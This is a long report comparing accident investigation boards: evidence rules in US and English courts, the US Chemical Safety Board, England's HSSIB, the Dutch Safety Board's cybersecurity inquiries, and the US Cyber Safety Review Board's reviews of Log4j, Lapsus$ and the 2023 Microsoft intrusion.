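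Suppose the Tiger Moth had carried a cockpit voice recorder, and the same accident had happened once in Dorset and once in Kansas, where the NTSB would investigate. The table shows what the Rogers family could use in a claim for damages in each place.

| Item in the file | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| The final report's conclusion on the cause | No | Yes, and the judge decides its weight |
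| Investigators' measurements of the wreckage | Yes, from the factual report | Yes, from the published report |
| The pilot's answers, as the investigators summarised them | Yes, from the factual report, if the ordinary evidence rules allow it | Yes, if the published report includes them |
| The full record of the pilot's interview | Section 1154 does not protect it, but the ordinary evidence rules apply | Only by order of the High Court, which would almost certainly refuse |
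| The cockpit recording | Only if a fair trial requires it, and under seal | Only if the High Court finds that disclosure outweighs the harm to investigations |
| An investigator's testimony | Facts only, with the general counsel's approval | Possible, but the report normally takes its place |
| The owner's maintenance records | Yes, from the owner | Yes, from the owner |

In Kansas, the family would have to pay an expert to work out the cause again from the investigators' facts. In Dorset, they could rely on the AAIB's explanation but probably couldn't check exactly what Hoyle told the inspectors, so they might never learn of an admission he made in the interview if the AAIB left it out of its report.

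### The candour argument

The main argument for these protections is that people speak more freely to investigators when the law protects what they say, that this leads to better findings, and that better findings prevent more harm than courts cause by deciding cases without the protected evidence. Outside aviation, the same argument underlies protected interviews in health care and no-fault clauses in AI bills.

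The first step has less evidence behind it than its frequent repetition suggests. In the Shoreham case, Singh cited no data for the chilling effect. He knew of a 2010 decision in which the Ontario Court of Appeal allowed the release of a cockpit recording and noted that nobody had produced evidence of such an effect. He set that decision aside because it concerned Canadian law, which is a fair legal point but not evidence that the effect exists.

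Some evidence suggests that using published reports in court does little to discourage witnesses from cooperating with investigators. Leggatt noted several earlier cases in which English courts had received AAIB reports without objection, yet the Court of Appeal observed in *Scott Hoyle v Julia Mary Rogers and Another* (2014) that the AAIB enjoyed a high degree of cooperation and hardly ever needed its powers of compulsion. This evidence is weak because witnesses may not have known about the earlier cases. After the appeal, the law firm CMS thought the effect on witnesses remained to be seen.

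Leggatt went further and saw "no reasonable basis" for the worry that witnesses would be less open with inspectors. He reasoned that inspectors don't name witnesses in their reports, and that litigants would have more reason to track those witnesses down if a court couldn't use the report. This is convincing for a bystander who saw the crash, but less so for Hoyle, the surviving pilot. Everyone knew who he was, and the report repeated his poor answer about spins. A pilot who has read the judgment might well answer an inspector's questions more carefully.

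Protection for private statements is harder to test, because English courts have almost never removed it. A pilot facing prosecution would probably say less if the police could read the interview. As a partial comparison, the NTSB often puts interview transcripts in its public dockets, and most of its interviews are still voluntary. So people do talk without English-style secrecy, but that doesn't show how much they hold back.

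For the second step, the importance of candour depends on the accident. In the Tiger Moth case, the inspectors had eyewitnesses, satellite positions and the wreckage, and could have reached much the same view even if Hoyle had said nothing. The East Palestine investigators depended more on candour, because they learned of the contractor's temperature messages from an employee's interview. Interviews probably matter most for establishing what people knew or why they took a shortcut, since no instrument records that. The East Palestine employee spoke without the protection an English witness would have had, so the example supports the second step better than the first.

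The third step weighs the lives saved by better findings against the harm from losing evidence, and nobody seems to have measured either. Better findings save lives only if someone acts on them, and regulators often don't. The harm from losing evidence also varies. Excluding a board's conclusion does little harm to a plaintiff who has the same facts and can afford an expert, but excluding a confession does much more if it is the only proof. Lawsuits can also improve safety by making carelessness expensive, which the argument often leaves out.

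Victims' families object that these limits hurt them most. A public agency has spent a year finding out why their relative died, with the manufacturer's engineers taking part, and an American jury isn't allowed to hear its conclusion. The usual reply is that families can still use the facts, and that the board doesn't apply the legal test for negligence and can't be cross-examined on its reasoning. Both points are true, but in England they only affect how much weight a judge gives the report. Bevan (2014), in *Rogers and another v Hoyle [2014] EWCA Civ 257*, said it was the pilot's insurer that tried to exclude the report, and called the decision to admit it common sense.

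Families at English inquests have a different reason to object. Those who hope to see managers questioned in public gain little from a report that the jury must accept. At the inquest into the deaths of seven people when a tram overturned in Croydon, the coroner paused after weeks of evidence, mainly from rail investigators and police, to decide whether the jury should hear anyone else (South London Coroner, *Norfolk Ruling*, 2021).

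The case for protecting private statements is stronger than the case for excluding published reports. Even if candour mattered less than its defenders believe, it would be unfair to compel a pilot to answer a safety inspector and then give the answers to a prosecutor. Those criticised in a published report have already commented on it, and a judge can discount its weak parts. Excluding reports is easier to justify in the United States, which has juries and the party system, mainly because it keeps litigation out of the investigation. The rule would be reasonable even if it did not make witnesses more honest.

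## Boards for chemical plants, hospitals and all sectors

Air crashes are hard to miss, aircraft carry recorders, and investigators deal repeatedly with the same few manufacturers and airlines. Governments have copied aviation's independent investigation boards in fields with fewer of these advantages. The United States has a board for chemical accidents, England has one for health care, and the Netherlands has a single board for almost everything, including software failures.

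### The US Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 because existing agencies were not investigating major chemical disasters well enough. It modelled the CSB on the NTSB, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026). Like the NTSB, the CSB has five seats, and its members had the same protection from dismissal until the ruling in *Slaughter*. The CSB investigates accidental releases that cause a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. It can issue subpoenas, enter the site and demand written answers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the labor secretary must respond to its recommendations within 180 days but may reject them.

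The CSB's "conclusions, findings, or recommendations" cannot be used as evidence in suits for damages. As worded, this bar is narrower than the NTSB's, which covers whole reports, so a plaintiff has more room to argue that a plain fact in a CSB report is admissible.

AllGov's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB)* records that the board did not open until January 1998. The Clinton administration had wanted to save the money and leave the investigations to the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces. The claim that the CSB duplicates those two agencies therefore predates its first investigation.

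On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. Hot liquid spilled out of an old vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined BP about $21 million for safety violations. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) examined why BP had put trailers so close to a hazardous unit, why it had kept such an old stack, and how cost cuts and operator fatigue had contributed. It also criticised OSHA for doing too few thorough inspections, a criticism OSHA was unlikely to make of itself. Five months after the explosion, the CSB urged BP to appoint an independent panel on safety culture at its American refineries, and BP did.

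Several agencies visit the same site and interview the same people, but they are looking for different things. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, told WTOP News that the CSB can examine causes "that aren't necessarily covered by regulations or standards". Its work can also help the enforcers, because its recommendations play an important part in how companies comply with OSHA's standard for highly hazardous chemicals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*.

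#### Transocean and the edge of the board's authority

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. The CSB began investigating in June and sent five subpoenas to Transocean, the rig's owner, which contested them. The CSB's statute covers releases from a "stationary source", and Transocean argued that a floating rig is a vessel. It also relied on a clause that leaves marine oil spills to the NTSB.

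A federal judge in Houston enforced the subpoenas in 2013, and an appeals court agreed by two votes to one in September 2014. The majority reasoned that the rig was stationary when it exploded because it was attached to the well and holding its position over it. They also thought the CSB was investigating the gas release and explosion, not the oil spill that followed. The dissenting judge, Edith Jones, thought Congress had given the two boards separate jurisdictions and that a rig afloat at sea fell outside the CSB's.

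The CSB won, but it published the last volumes of its report in April 2016, six years after the explosion and five years after a presidential commission reported. At East Palestine, the threat of a subpoena was enough, perhaps because no railroad can seriously argue that the NTSB lacks authority over trains. When the limits of a board's authority are unclear, a well-funded company can challenge them in court.

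#### Thirty years without a reporting rule

The 1990 Act directed the CSB to issue a rule requiring companies to report accidents to it. For most of its existence the CSB had no such rule, and it learned of accidents from the news and from other agencies. GAO urged it to issue one in 2008. The board asked for public comments in 2009 but did not go on to issue a rule. Environmental groups sued, and in February 2019 a federal judge gave the board a year to issue it.

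Since 2020, companies have had eight hours to report a release that causes a death, an injury needing a hospital stay or at least $1 million in property damage. Before then, without such reports, nobody could tell how common these accidents were or whether the ones the CSB investigated were typical. The rule may not have seemed urgent because the CSB, with around 50 staff, could never have investigated every such release.

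#### Quarrels and empty seats

The CSB also damaged itself under Rafael Moure-Eraso, who became chair in 2010. In 2014 a congressional investigation described retaliation against whistleblowers and the loss of experienced investigators, while the EPA's inspector general, who also oversees the CSB, found that the board's leaders had used private email for official business. In January 2015 the members voted two to one to give the chair more authority. Moure-Eraso resigned that March under pressure from the White House.

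Investigations took a long time in those years. An explosion at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, killed seven people in April 2010, and the board took four years to issue its final report.

For more than a year from the spring of 2020, the CSB's board had one member, Katherine Lemos. It could still act because the CSB's rules reduce its quorum to the number of members in office when there are fewer than three. A fixed quorum like the NTSB's would have stopped it from adopting reports. But with only one member, the CSB lost the main benefit of a board, which is that members with different views must agree on a text. Later members cleared the backlog of old cases.

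#### Whether the CSB is funded and working

President Trump has repeatedly asked Congress to stop funding the CSB. OPB (2026) counts the fiscal year 2027 budget request as the sixth attempt. The president can't abolish the board alone because it exists by statute, as Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025) points out. Without funding, however, the board would close even if the statute remained in force. In a budget document published in the summer of 2025, the CSB expected to start closing before the fiscal year ended, according to AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025).

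Congress refused, and in January 2026 it settled on $14 million for the CSB for fiscal 2026, after the House had proposed $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million, as Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reported. The dispute resumed a few months later. On 26 May a tank imploded at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. The CSB opened an investigation within a day, as the House Appropriations Committee prepared to debate a cut to $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. The committee instead backed $14 million, KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reported.

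That figure isn't yet law. A stopgap measure funds federal agencies at roughly their 2026 levels until 11 December 2026, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). At the start of December, the CSB has money and open investigations, but it can't count on funding for the full fiscal year.

Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, who represents Longview in the House, said in May that three of the board's five seats were vacant, according to Common Dreams' *'Profits Over Safety'*. Bloomberg Government noted that the administration can stall the board's work even if Congress keeps funding it. Leaving seats empty is an obvious way to do that.

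The chemical industry wants to keep the CSB. The Chlorine Institute, which represents chlorine producers and distributors, told The Spokesman-Review that it was "deeply concerned" about the proposal to close the board. Companies get free engineering lessons from the board's investigations of one another's disasters, and the board can't fine them. The board does not appear too gentle, despite this support. Early in 2026 it publicly opposed the administration's plan to loosen the EPA's chemical accident rules, calling it "a significant step backwards", even though its funding depended partly on that administration.

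### England's board for health care

England's health investigators started in 2017 as a branch of a National Health Service (NHS) body. The government modelled the branch on the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, according to Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?* The health branch's successor, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), opened in October 2023 under the *Health and Care Act 2022*. The Act bars HSSIB from deciding blame, legal liability or whether a regulator should act against anyone.

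Hospitals don't have aviation's clear threshold for when to investigate. Very ill patients die despite good care, so an investigator may have to study a death closely just to learn whether anything went wrong. There are also far too many harmful incidents for one small body to examine. The Act therefore lets HSSIB choose what to investigate, though the health secretary may direct it to investigate something in particular. HSSIB's *Investigator training and statutory powers* gives the criteria for choosing as the potential harm, the scale of the problem, health inequalities and the potential for improvement.

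These criteria favour recurring problems over single disasters. HSSIB has investigated how the NHS coordinates care for people with long-term conditions, and has carried out a series of investigations into mental health wards. Investigators use one patient's case as an example and compare it with practice at other hospitals, national guidance and the design of equipment. They can find weaknesses that no single hospital would notice. However, a bereaved family may see a report on the general problem and never learn exactly what happened to their relative.

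England still investigates some cases individually. HSSIB's predecessor also examined individual stillbirths, newborn deaths and severe brain injuries during labour. When HSSIB opened, that programme moved to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator that inspects hospitals and can prosecute them.

#### Protected interviews

HSSIB's investigators can enter premises, seize items and compel people to speak to them. In return, the law protects what they collect, an arrangement known as a "safe space". Almost anything HSSIB holds for an investigation into a patient safety incident is protected unless it is already lawfully public. Section 124 of the Act makes it a crime to disclose protected material knowingly or recklessly if the person knows or suspects that the disclosure is prohibited.

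HSSIB's *Sharing information* lists exceptions to this protection, including disclosures that address a serious and continuing safety risk and disclosures that the High Court orders. HSSIB may also use protected material in its own final report if it decides that the benefit to patients outweighs the risk of discouraging future witnesses. This is the balancing test from aviation law, except that the investigators apply it to their own reports.

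The protection also covers the reports, which are not usually admissible in court, according to HSSIB's *How we investigate*. English law therefore protects reports on hospital care more than reports on aircraft accidents. If an air ambulance crashed, a judge hearing a claim for damages could read the AAIB's report on the crash, but normally not an HSSIB report on the patient's treatment. Hospitals don't obviously need the stricter rule, although doctors probably face complaints and lawsuits more often than pilots do and may be more wary of speaking.

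The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), which decides patients' complaints, objected to being excluded from the safe space. Its *Health and Care Bill* (2022) supported creating HSSIB but warned that the secrecy would stop PHSO from "achieving justice for patients who have been failed by the NHS". It added that PHSO also investigates in private, so giving PHSO the material would not make an interview public.

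A nurse may fear a finding against them more than a newspaper story, and the ombudsman's job is to make findings on complaints. The ombudsman can still get the hospital's own records and question the nurse. It does not get anything the nurse said only to the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), and sometimes that will be what the family needs to know.

#### The plan to move HSSIB into the regulator

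In July 2025 Penny Dash's review of patient safety recommended making HSSIB a separate branch of the CQC. Dash found that too many bodies had overlapping duties, and that investigations produced many recommendations without tangible improvements. The government accepted the proposal and put it in a Health Bill in May 2026. In a fact sheet on the plan, *Health Bill* (2026), it argued that hospitals would take a recommendation more seriously if it came from their regulator. The government promised to keep the safe space and to delay the move until the CQC had recovered from its own serious problems.

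The complaint about recommendations is serious and applies to most safety boards. A regulator can at least check whether a hospital has made a change. But the merger would have recreated the conflict of interest that Congress removed from the NTSB in 1974. If a hospital's care was poor partly because the CQC had inspected it badly, an investigator inside the CQC would have had to report their own employer's failure.

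The CQC itself saw a conflict of interest. According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, it told a Commons committee that its regulators could ask a court to admit a protected report while its investigators argued against them. In a Commons debate in July, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review*, one MP added that the CQC has a legal duty to act on information it receives, so staff might doubt that what they told its investigators would stay with them. Internal barriers could have kept the files apart, but the safe space only works if staff believe in it, and a frightened nurse might not have trusted those barriers.

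HSSIB, which the health department sponsors, did not openly oppose the plan. In May it said it was concentrating on keeping investigation separate from regulation within the CQC (HSSIB, 2026). Others, including a network of hospital safety managers and a cross-party group of MPs, objected more loudly.

In October 2026 the government dropped the plan, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). The bill was by then in the House of Lords, and in mid-November its text still contained the transfer. The government intended to revisit it in the Lords, according to Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026). HSSIB continues to work under the 2022 Act and will survive if the Lords and Commons make the change ministers have promised.

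### The Dutch Safety Board

The Dutch Safety Board opened in February 2005, replacing a board that had covered only transport. That limit had come to look arbitrary after two disasters for which the Netherlands had no permanent investigators. In May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in a residential part of Enschede and killed 23 people, and on New Year's Day 2001 a café fire in Volendam killed 14.

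The board's statute lets it investigate events that kill or injure people, damage property or the environment, or create a danger of such harm, so near misses count. It must investigate certain accidents, mainly in aviation, shipping, rail and large chemical plants, where European or international rules require it. It chooses its other investigations, looking for cases with lessons beyond the event itself. It can demand information and enter premises. Dutch law limits the use of its reports and witness statements as evidence in court, and ministers must respond to the recommendations they receive.

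The board has used this freedom widely. It led the international investigation after Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, and concluded that a Buk missile had destroyed the aircraft, but left prosecutors to determine who fired it. In 2015 it reported on gas extraction in Groningen, which had been causing small earthquakes for years, and found that residents' safety had played no part in production decisions until 2013. It later examined the government's handling of the Covid-19 pandemic. Reports on governments can have large political effects without assigning legal blame. Two ministers resigned in 2006 when the board reported on a fire that had killed 11 people in a detention centre at Schiphol airport.

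#### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into its systems and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of around 300,000 internet users, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and cancelled the false certificates it had found, but did not warn the public or the government. The attack became public at the end of August, after a user in Iran noticed a browser warning.

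The Dutch government relied on DigiNotar's certificates for many of its online services. It couldn't reject them overnight because tax and other systems would have stopped working, so it asked Microsoft to delay the update that would have blocked them in the Netherlands, and Microsoft agreed. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

A private security firm, Fox-IT, did the forensic work and found weak passwords, outdated software and servers without virus protection at DigiNotar. The Dutch Safety Board asked why so many public bodies had trusted the company. In its report of June 2012, it found that their leaders had treated digital security as a matter for technicians and had not considered what would happen if a supplier of certificates failed. Outside supervision had relied heavily on audits of DigiNotar's procedures, and these audits had missed how poor its security was. The board recommended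 that the heads of public bodies take responsibility for digital security themselves and account for how they manage it. The government then set up a task force to teach them how to do this.

The report came out ten months after the scandal broke, and almost ten years before the US government created a cyber safety board.

#### Citrix

The next large case involved a product that thousands of organisations used. Citrix, an American company, sells systems that let employees log in to their employer's network remotely. On 17 December 2019 it announced a flaw that let outsiders run their own code on these systems, and it offered a workaround but no fix. By the second week of January attackers were exploiting the flaw, and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider switching the systems off. Many ministries, councils and hospitals did so, and their staff had to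 travel to the office. Citrix released fixes in the second half of January.

The board published *Vulnerable through software* in December 2021, after widening the inquiry to similar flaws in other companies' products. It found that some organisations had received no warning even though somebody knew they were exposed. The national centre's legal task covered the government and vital infrastructure, so it could not freely pass on what it knew about other organisations. Volunteer security researchers scanned the internet and warned many of these organisations instead.

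The board recommended that the Dutch government make sure every potential victim gets a warning, including those who haven't asked for one. Software manufacturers gain by selling quickly, while their customers suffer most of the damage from a flaw. The board also wanted manufacturers to work together on safer products, customers to set security requirements jointly, and the European Commission to make manufacturers legally responsible for the consequences of insecure software.

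Dutch law changed in 2022 to let the national centre share more information, and the European Union adopted a law on the security of digital products in 2024. It is hard to tell how much the board contributed to either change, because officials already knew of both problems. Still, its recommendations went to the people who could fix those problems. An investigation limited to Citrix's code could have explained the flaw without explaining why a hospital never heard about it.

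### One broad board or one for each sector

The usual argument for specialised boards is that investigators need to know their field. In *The Case for a US Disaster Review Board*, the meteorologist Mike Smith proposes an American board for natural disasters and credits part of the NTSB's success to its "underlying focus on transportation". He would exclude pandemics because they need different expertise. A board's scope also has to suit its field. *How Transportation Safety Review Can Play a Role in Regulating Law Enforcement*, by the economist Paul Heaton in The Regulatory Review, proposes a similar board for police violence. Heaton notes that police violence is sometimes the only way to protect people, so not every violent event is a failure of the system.

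The NTSB's field is fairly broad. The same five members vote on corroded pipelines and airliner collision-avoidance systems, though understanding one doesn't mean understanding the other. The skills that carry over are securing evidence, interviewing frightened witnesses and tracing an operator's mistake back to a decision in an office. The Dutch board applied these skills to computing and produced two useful reports. Finland's safety investigators, who also cover more than transport, have since investigated a large theft of data from the City of Helsinki.

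The Dutch evidence shows that a board can cover many fields and still do good work, but not that generalists can manage without specialists. Before the board started, Fox-IT had worked out how the intruder got into DigiNotar, and Citrix had identified the flaw in its own software. The board's best findings were about management, supervision and warnings. Neither case tested whether it could discover an unknown technical fault in software that only the manufacturer understood, and its legal powers would have been little help against engineers in another country.

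A board that covers all sectors also has to neglect some of them. The Dutch Safety Board published its reports on DigiNotar and Citrix nine years apart, although in 2020 it studied what happens to patients when hospital computers fail. The CSB investigates chemical accidents continually and has issued more than 1,000 recommendations, according to WTOP News. This experience means its engineers can recognise recurring faults.

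Specialised boards, however, are easier to close. The CSB's $14 million is a tiny part of the federal budget, but it is a separate line that a president can propose to delete, and HSSIB was small enough for a review to treat it as unnecessary. A board that covers several sectors has some protection if it investigates air crashes, because abolishing it would break the country's international obligations. The dismissals at the NTSB showed that this protection is far from complete, and a government can cut one branch of a large board more quietly than it could close a separate agency.

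Dividing investigations among specialised boards also causes disputes over jurisdiction. Transocean argued for years that the NTSB, not the CSB, had jurisdiction over its drilling rig. Under the Dutch statute, that argument would not have mattered, because one board could have investigated the explosion whether the rig counted as a ship or a factory.

A country can get much of the benefit of both single-sector and multi-sector boards by putting specialist offices under one board, as the NTSB does for different kinds of transport. Chemical investigators in such an agency would share its lawyers and laboratories, and would not have to rely on a board with only one member. But they would have to compete with aviation investigators for money, and Congress gives more attention to plane crashes than to chemical leaks.

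## The Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 to 2025

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in May 2021, five months after the US government discovered that Russian intelligence had broken into several of its agencies. The hackers had hidden malicious code in software made by SolarWinds. A president can issue an order much faster than Congress can pass a law, but can't use one to grant subpoena power or to spend money that Congress hasn't provided.

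The White House modeled the new board on the NTSB, but gave it no budget of its own, no full-time members and no investigators. It first met in February 2022, after the Dutch Safety Board had published both its software reports. Its 15 members were unpaid volunteers, eight from government agencies and seven from the private sector, according to ProPublica. Robert Silvers, an undersecretary at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), chaired it, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was the deputy. The board sat within DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and its charter required CISA to lend it five full-time staff. In October 2022, after its first review, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) was still asking for them, and members had been covering for the staff shortage in their own time.

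Silvers defended the design. He told ProPublica that a new agency would be "exceedingly expensive", take many years to build and draw scarce experts away from the rest of government. He also thought that serving officials and executives had up-to-date knowledge and could act on the board's advice. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, co-wrote a Harvard report on how a "cyber NTSB" should work. She said the government had adopted none of the report's recommendations.

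### Who chose the cases and who judged them

Under the order, as published on govinfo, the homeland security secretary had to convene the board after any cyber incident serious enough for the government to set up a special group to coordinate its response. The secretary or the president could also assign other cases. In October 2021 the secretary delegated this power to CISA's director. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) lists the factors they considered, including how severe an incident was, whether a review would teach anything new and whether others had already published extensive analysis of it.

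These are sensible factors, but the board did not apply them. CISA defends the government's civilian networks, so its director could often decide whether the board would review an attack that CISA had failed to stop. The NTSB, by contrast, must investigate every civil aircraft accident, regardless of whom the findings might embarrass.

The executives on the board raised a different problem because, unlike the engineers whom manufacturers send to NTSB investigations, they helped decide the findings. They had to step aside when a review examined the products of their employer or its competitors, which happened often because a few companies dominate the industry. Twelve members took part in the review of Microsoft. Three private-sector members, including Adkins, stepped aside, as did three officials, whose agencies sent colleagues instead. CISA, writing while that review was under way, counted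 four recusals.

In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, Greene (2025) proposed adding temporary voting members to replace those who step aside. Greene led the White House team that drafted the order and later joined the board, so he is a well-informed but not neutral critic.

### Log4j and Lapsus$

The board's first review concerned Log4j, a free program that records what a computer system does. Developers had built it into thousands of other products. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported a flaw in a feature that the project had accepted from a contributor in 2013. The flaw let attackers take control of a system, and somebody made it public before a fix was ready. Nobody had a list of where Log4j was used, so organisations had to search their own systems. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response.

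For its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed or sent questions to nearly 80 organisations and individuals. It learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure using the Log4j flaw and found that hackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted, though it warned that nobody collects reliable figures. It expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Its 19 recommendations included keeping an inventory of software and investing more in the security of open source projects. The Chinese government sent the board a statement but did not answer its question about whether China had penalised Alibaba.

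The review took 136 days, although the order had allowed 90. Afterwards the board described Log4j as an "easy" case for getting cooperation, because few of the organisations involved were under investigation over it. Some organisations still refused to supply information, so the board asked Congress for a statute and a limited subpoena power.

The second review covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. The board heard from nearly 40 organisations and individuals and used about 130 public sources, but some victims declined to take part. Its report, *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), describes mostly simple methods. Many companies confirmed an employee's identity by texting a code to their phone. In several cases the hackers had the employee's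 number moved to a SIM card they controlled and received the code themselves.

The board advised organisations to stop relying on text messages and asked the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone companies, to act against this fraud. The commission adopted new rules in November 2023, and its chairwoman said it was following the board's recommendation. This is a clearer result than many safety boards get from a single report. However, the security industry had already published a good deal about Lapsus$, and Greene thinks the case did not need a government board.

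### The Microsoft review

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. They used authentication tokens signed with a Microsoft key, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. Such a token shows the email system that a user has already logged in, so hackers who can forge one don't need a password.

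CISA's director assigned the case in August 2023, and DHS released the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) in April 2024. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) reproduces the review's main conclusions. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Microsoft did not notice the theft of its key until a customer detected the intrusion. In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. It told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

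Of the three reviews, this one most resembled an NTSB investigation. It dealt with a single failure, and Microsoft held much of the evidence. A private security firm could not easily have questioned Microsoft and then published such a harsh verdict.

Microsoft said it would carry out all of the board's recommendations. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to "Do Security" whenever security conflicted with another priority. Greene credits the board with getting one of the world's most valuable companies to act. The board deserves some of that credit, but the hack alone had given Microsoft good reason to change, and the company had started its main security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, months before the report. Nadella's instruction to staff also doesn't show that Microsoft's products became safer.

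Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a House committee in June 2024 that it was a mistake to put a company's competitors on a board reviewing it, and warned that other companies might not cooperate as Microsoft had. Adkins, the Google executive, had stepped aside from the review, so his complaint was more about how the board looked than about who wrote this report. His warning was more serious, because any company could legally refuse to answer the board.

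### Why the board never reviewed SolarWinds

The 2021 order required the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack. DHS and the White House instead assigned it the Log4j vulnerability, which had become public two months before the board's first meeting and was still a danger. Silvers told ProPublica that others had already "closely studied" SolarWinds and he wanted the board to work on cases where there was more to learn. DHS also called the 90-day deadline for the review unachievable.

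GAO concluded in a draft report that the board had not done what the order required. DHS objected, and GAO's final report in April 2024 recorded the task as "fully implemented". In place of a board report on SolarWinds, GAO accepted the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes, and a National Security Council review that is not public. GAO had not seen that review, but it had interviewed people who contributed to it.

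A review of the SolarWinds attack might have uncovered new information. In 2024 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had long known about, and refused to fix, a flaw that the SolarWinds hackers exploited. Its source was a whistleblower whom none of the official studies had identified or interviewed. Senator Ron Wyden argued that real oversight might have prevented the 2023 intrusion. DHS replied that the two attacks were quite different and that a SolarWinds review would not necessarily have exposed the later weaknesses. Nobody can now determine whether a review would have helped, and the board had no subpoena power, so it might not have found the whistleblower either.

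Wyden also suspected that the government avoided the case because a review would have had to document the government's own negligence. No direct evidence of this motive has become public. But DHS ran the detection system that had missed the attack, and DHS officials helped decide that the board should review something else.

### The Senate hearing of January 2024

In 2023 the Biden administration asked Congress to make the board permanent, with its own funding, full-time staff and a limited subpoena power that only the federal members could vote to use. The Senate's homeland security committee discussed the board's future on 17 January 2024, while the board was still working on its Microsoft review.

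In the transcript of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), Wheeler asked for an independent civilian agency with full-time investigators. If the NTSB worked like the cyber board, she said, the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta Air Lines executive would investigate plane crashes. In her view, the board's first two reports told people to update their software and use better login checks, which they already knew to do. She wanted investigators to trace each point where a process failed. That requires raw information from the time of the incident, and companies usually publish only what their lawyers have approved. Wheeler said a lawyer once told her to "shut up" while she was trying to stop data from leaking.

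John Miller spoke for the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 large technology companies. He supported the idea of the board but opposed giving it subpoena power. CISA was still writing rules under a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and Miller thought Congress should first see what information those rules produced. He also feared that subpoenas would damage CISA's cooperative relationship with companies. His last objection was that a board with company executives on it would be demanding evidence from their competitors, even if the executives had no vote on subpoenas.

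Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, answered the first point by comparing the reports under the 2022 law to the tabs on a folder, and said the board would need what was inside. Herr is right, because a notice that something happened rarely explains why. Miller's other two points are stronger, but they depend on the board's membership and its place inside CISA. Wheeler largely agreed with him about competitors. She said that the existing board "absolutely should not have subpoena power" and that an independent one should. Congress could have met both objections by creating the agency she wanted, but with the drawback that Silvers had warned about.

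Herr thought a board whose members had no possible conflicts of interest would know too little about the systems it examined. As a compromise, he proposed a core of full-time members alongside the part-time experts, with substitutes for anyone who had to step aside.

Miller's members also wanted the law to keep whatever they gave the board from being used in lawsuits or enforcement cases, or released under freedom of information requests. The NTSB's limits on using its material as evidence are set by statute, but the cyber board had no such statute.

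Senator Richard Blumenthal asked how to make sure anyone followed the board's advice, since many NTSB recommendations go unheeded. Herr pointed out that the NTSB can address an aviation report to the FAA, while the cyber board had to address many agencies and companies at once. He suggested requiring the two or three most important agencies to respond. By the summer of 2024, no member of Congress had introduced the administration's bill.

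### The dismissals and what followed

The board's fourth case was Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. The review began while companies were still dealing with the intrusion. Greene, who was also a senior CISA official at the time, recalls that some of them worried CISA would give the board information they had shared to get help. He spent much of late 2024 assuring them that it would not. He was astonished that companies felt safer sharing sensitive information with law enforcement and intelligence agencies than with CISA, whose only job was to defend networks. Greene now thinks that perhaps the biggest mistake in the board's design was not separating it clearly from CISA and other agencies.

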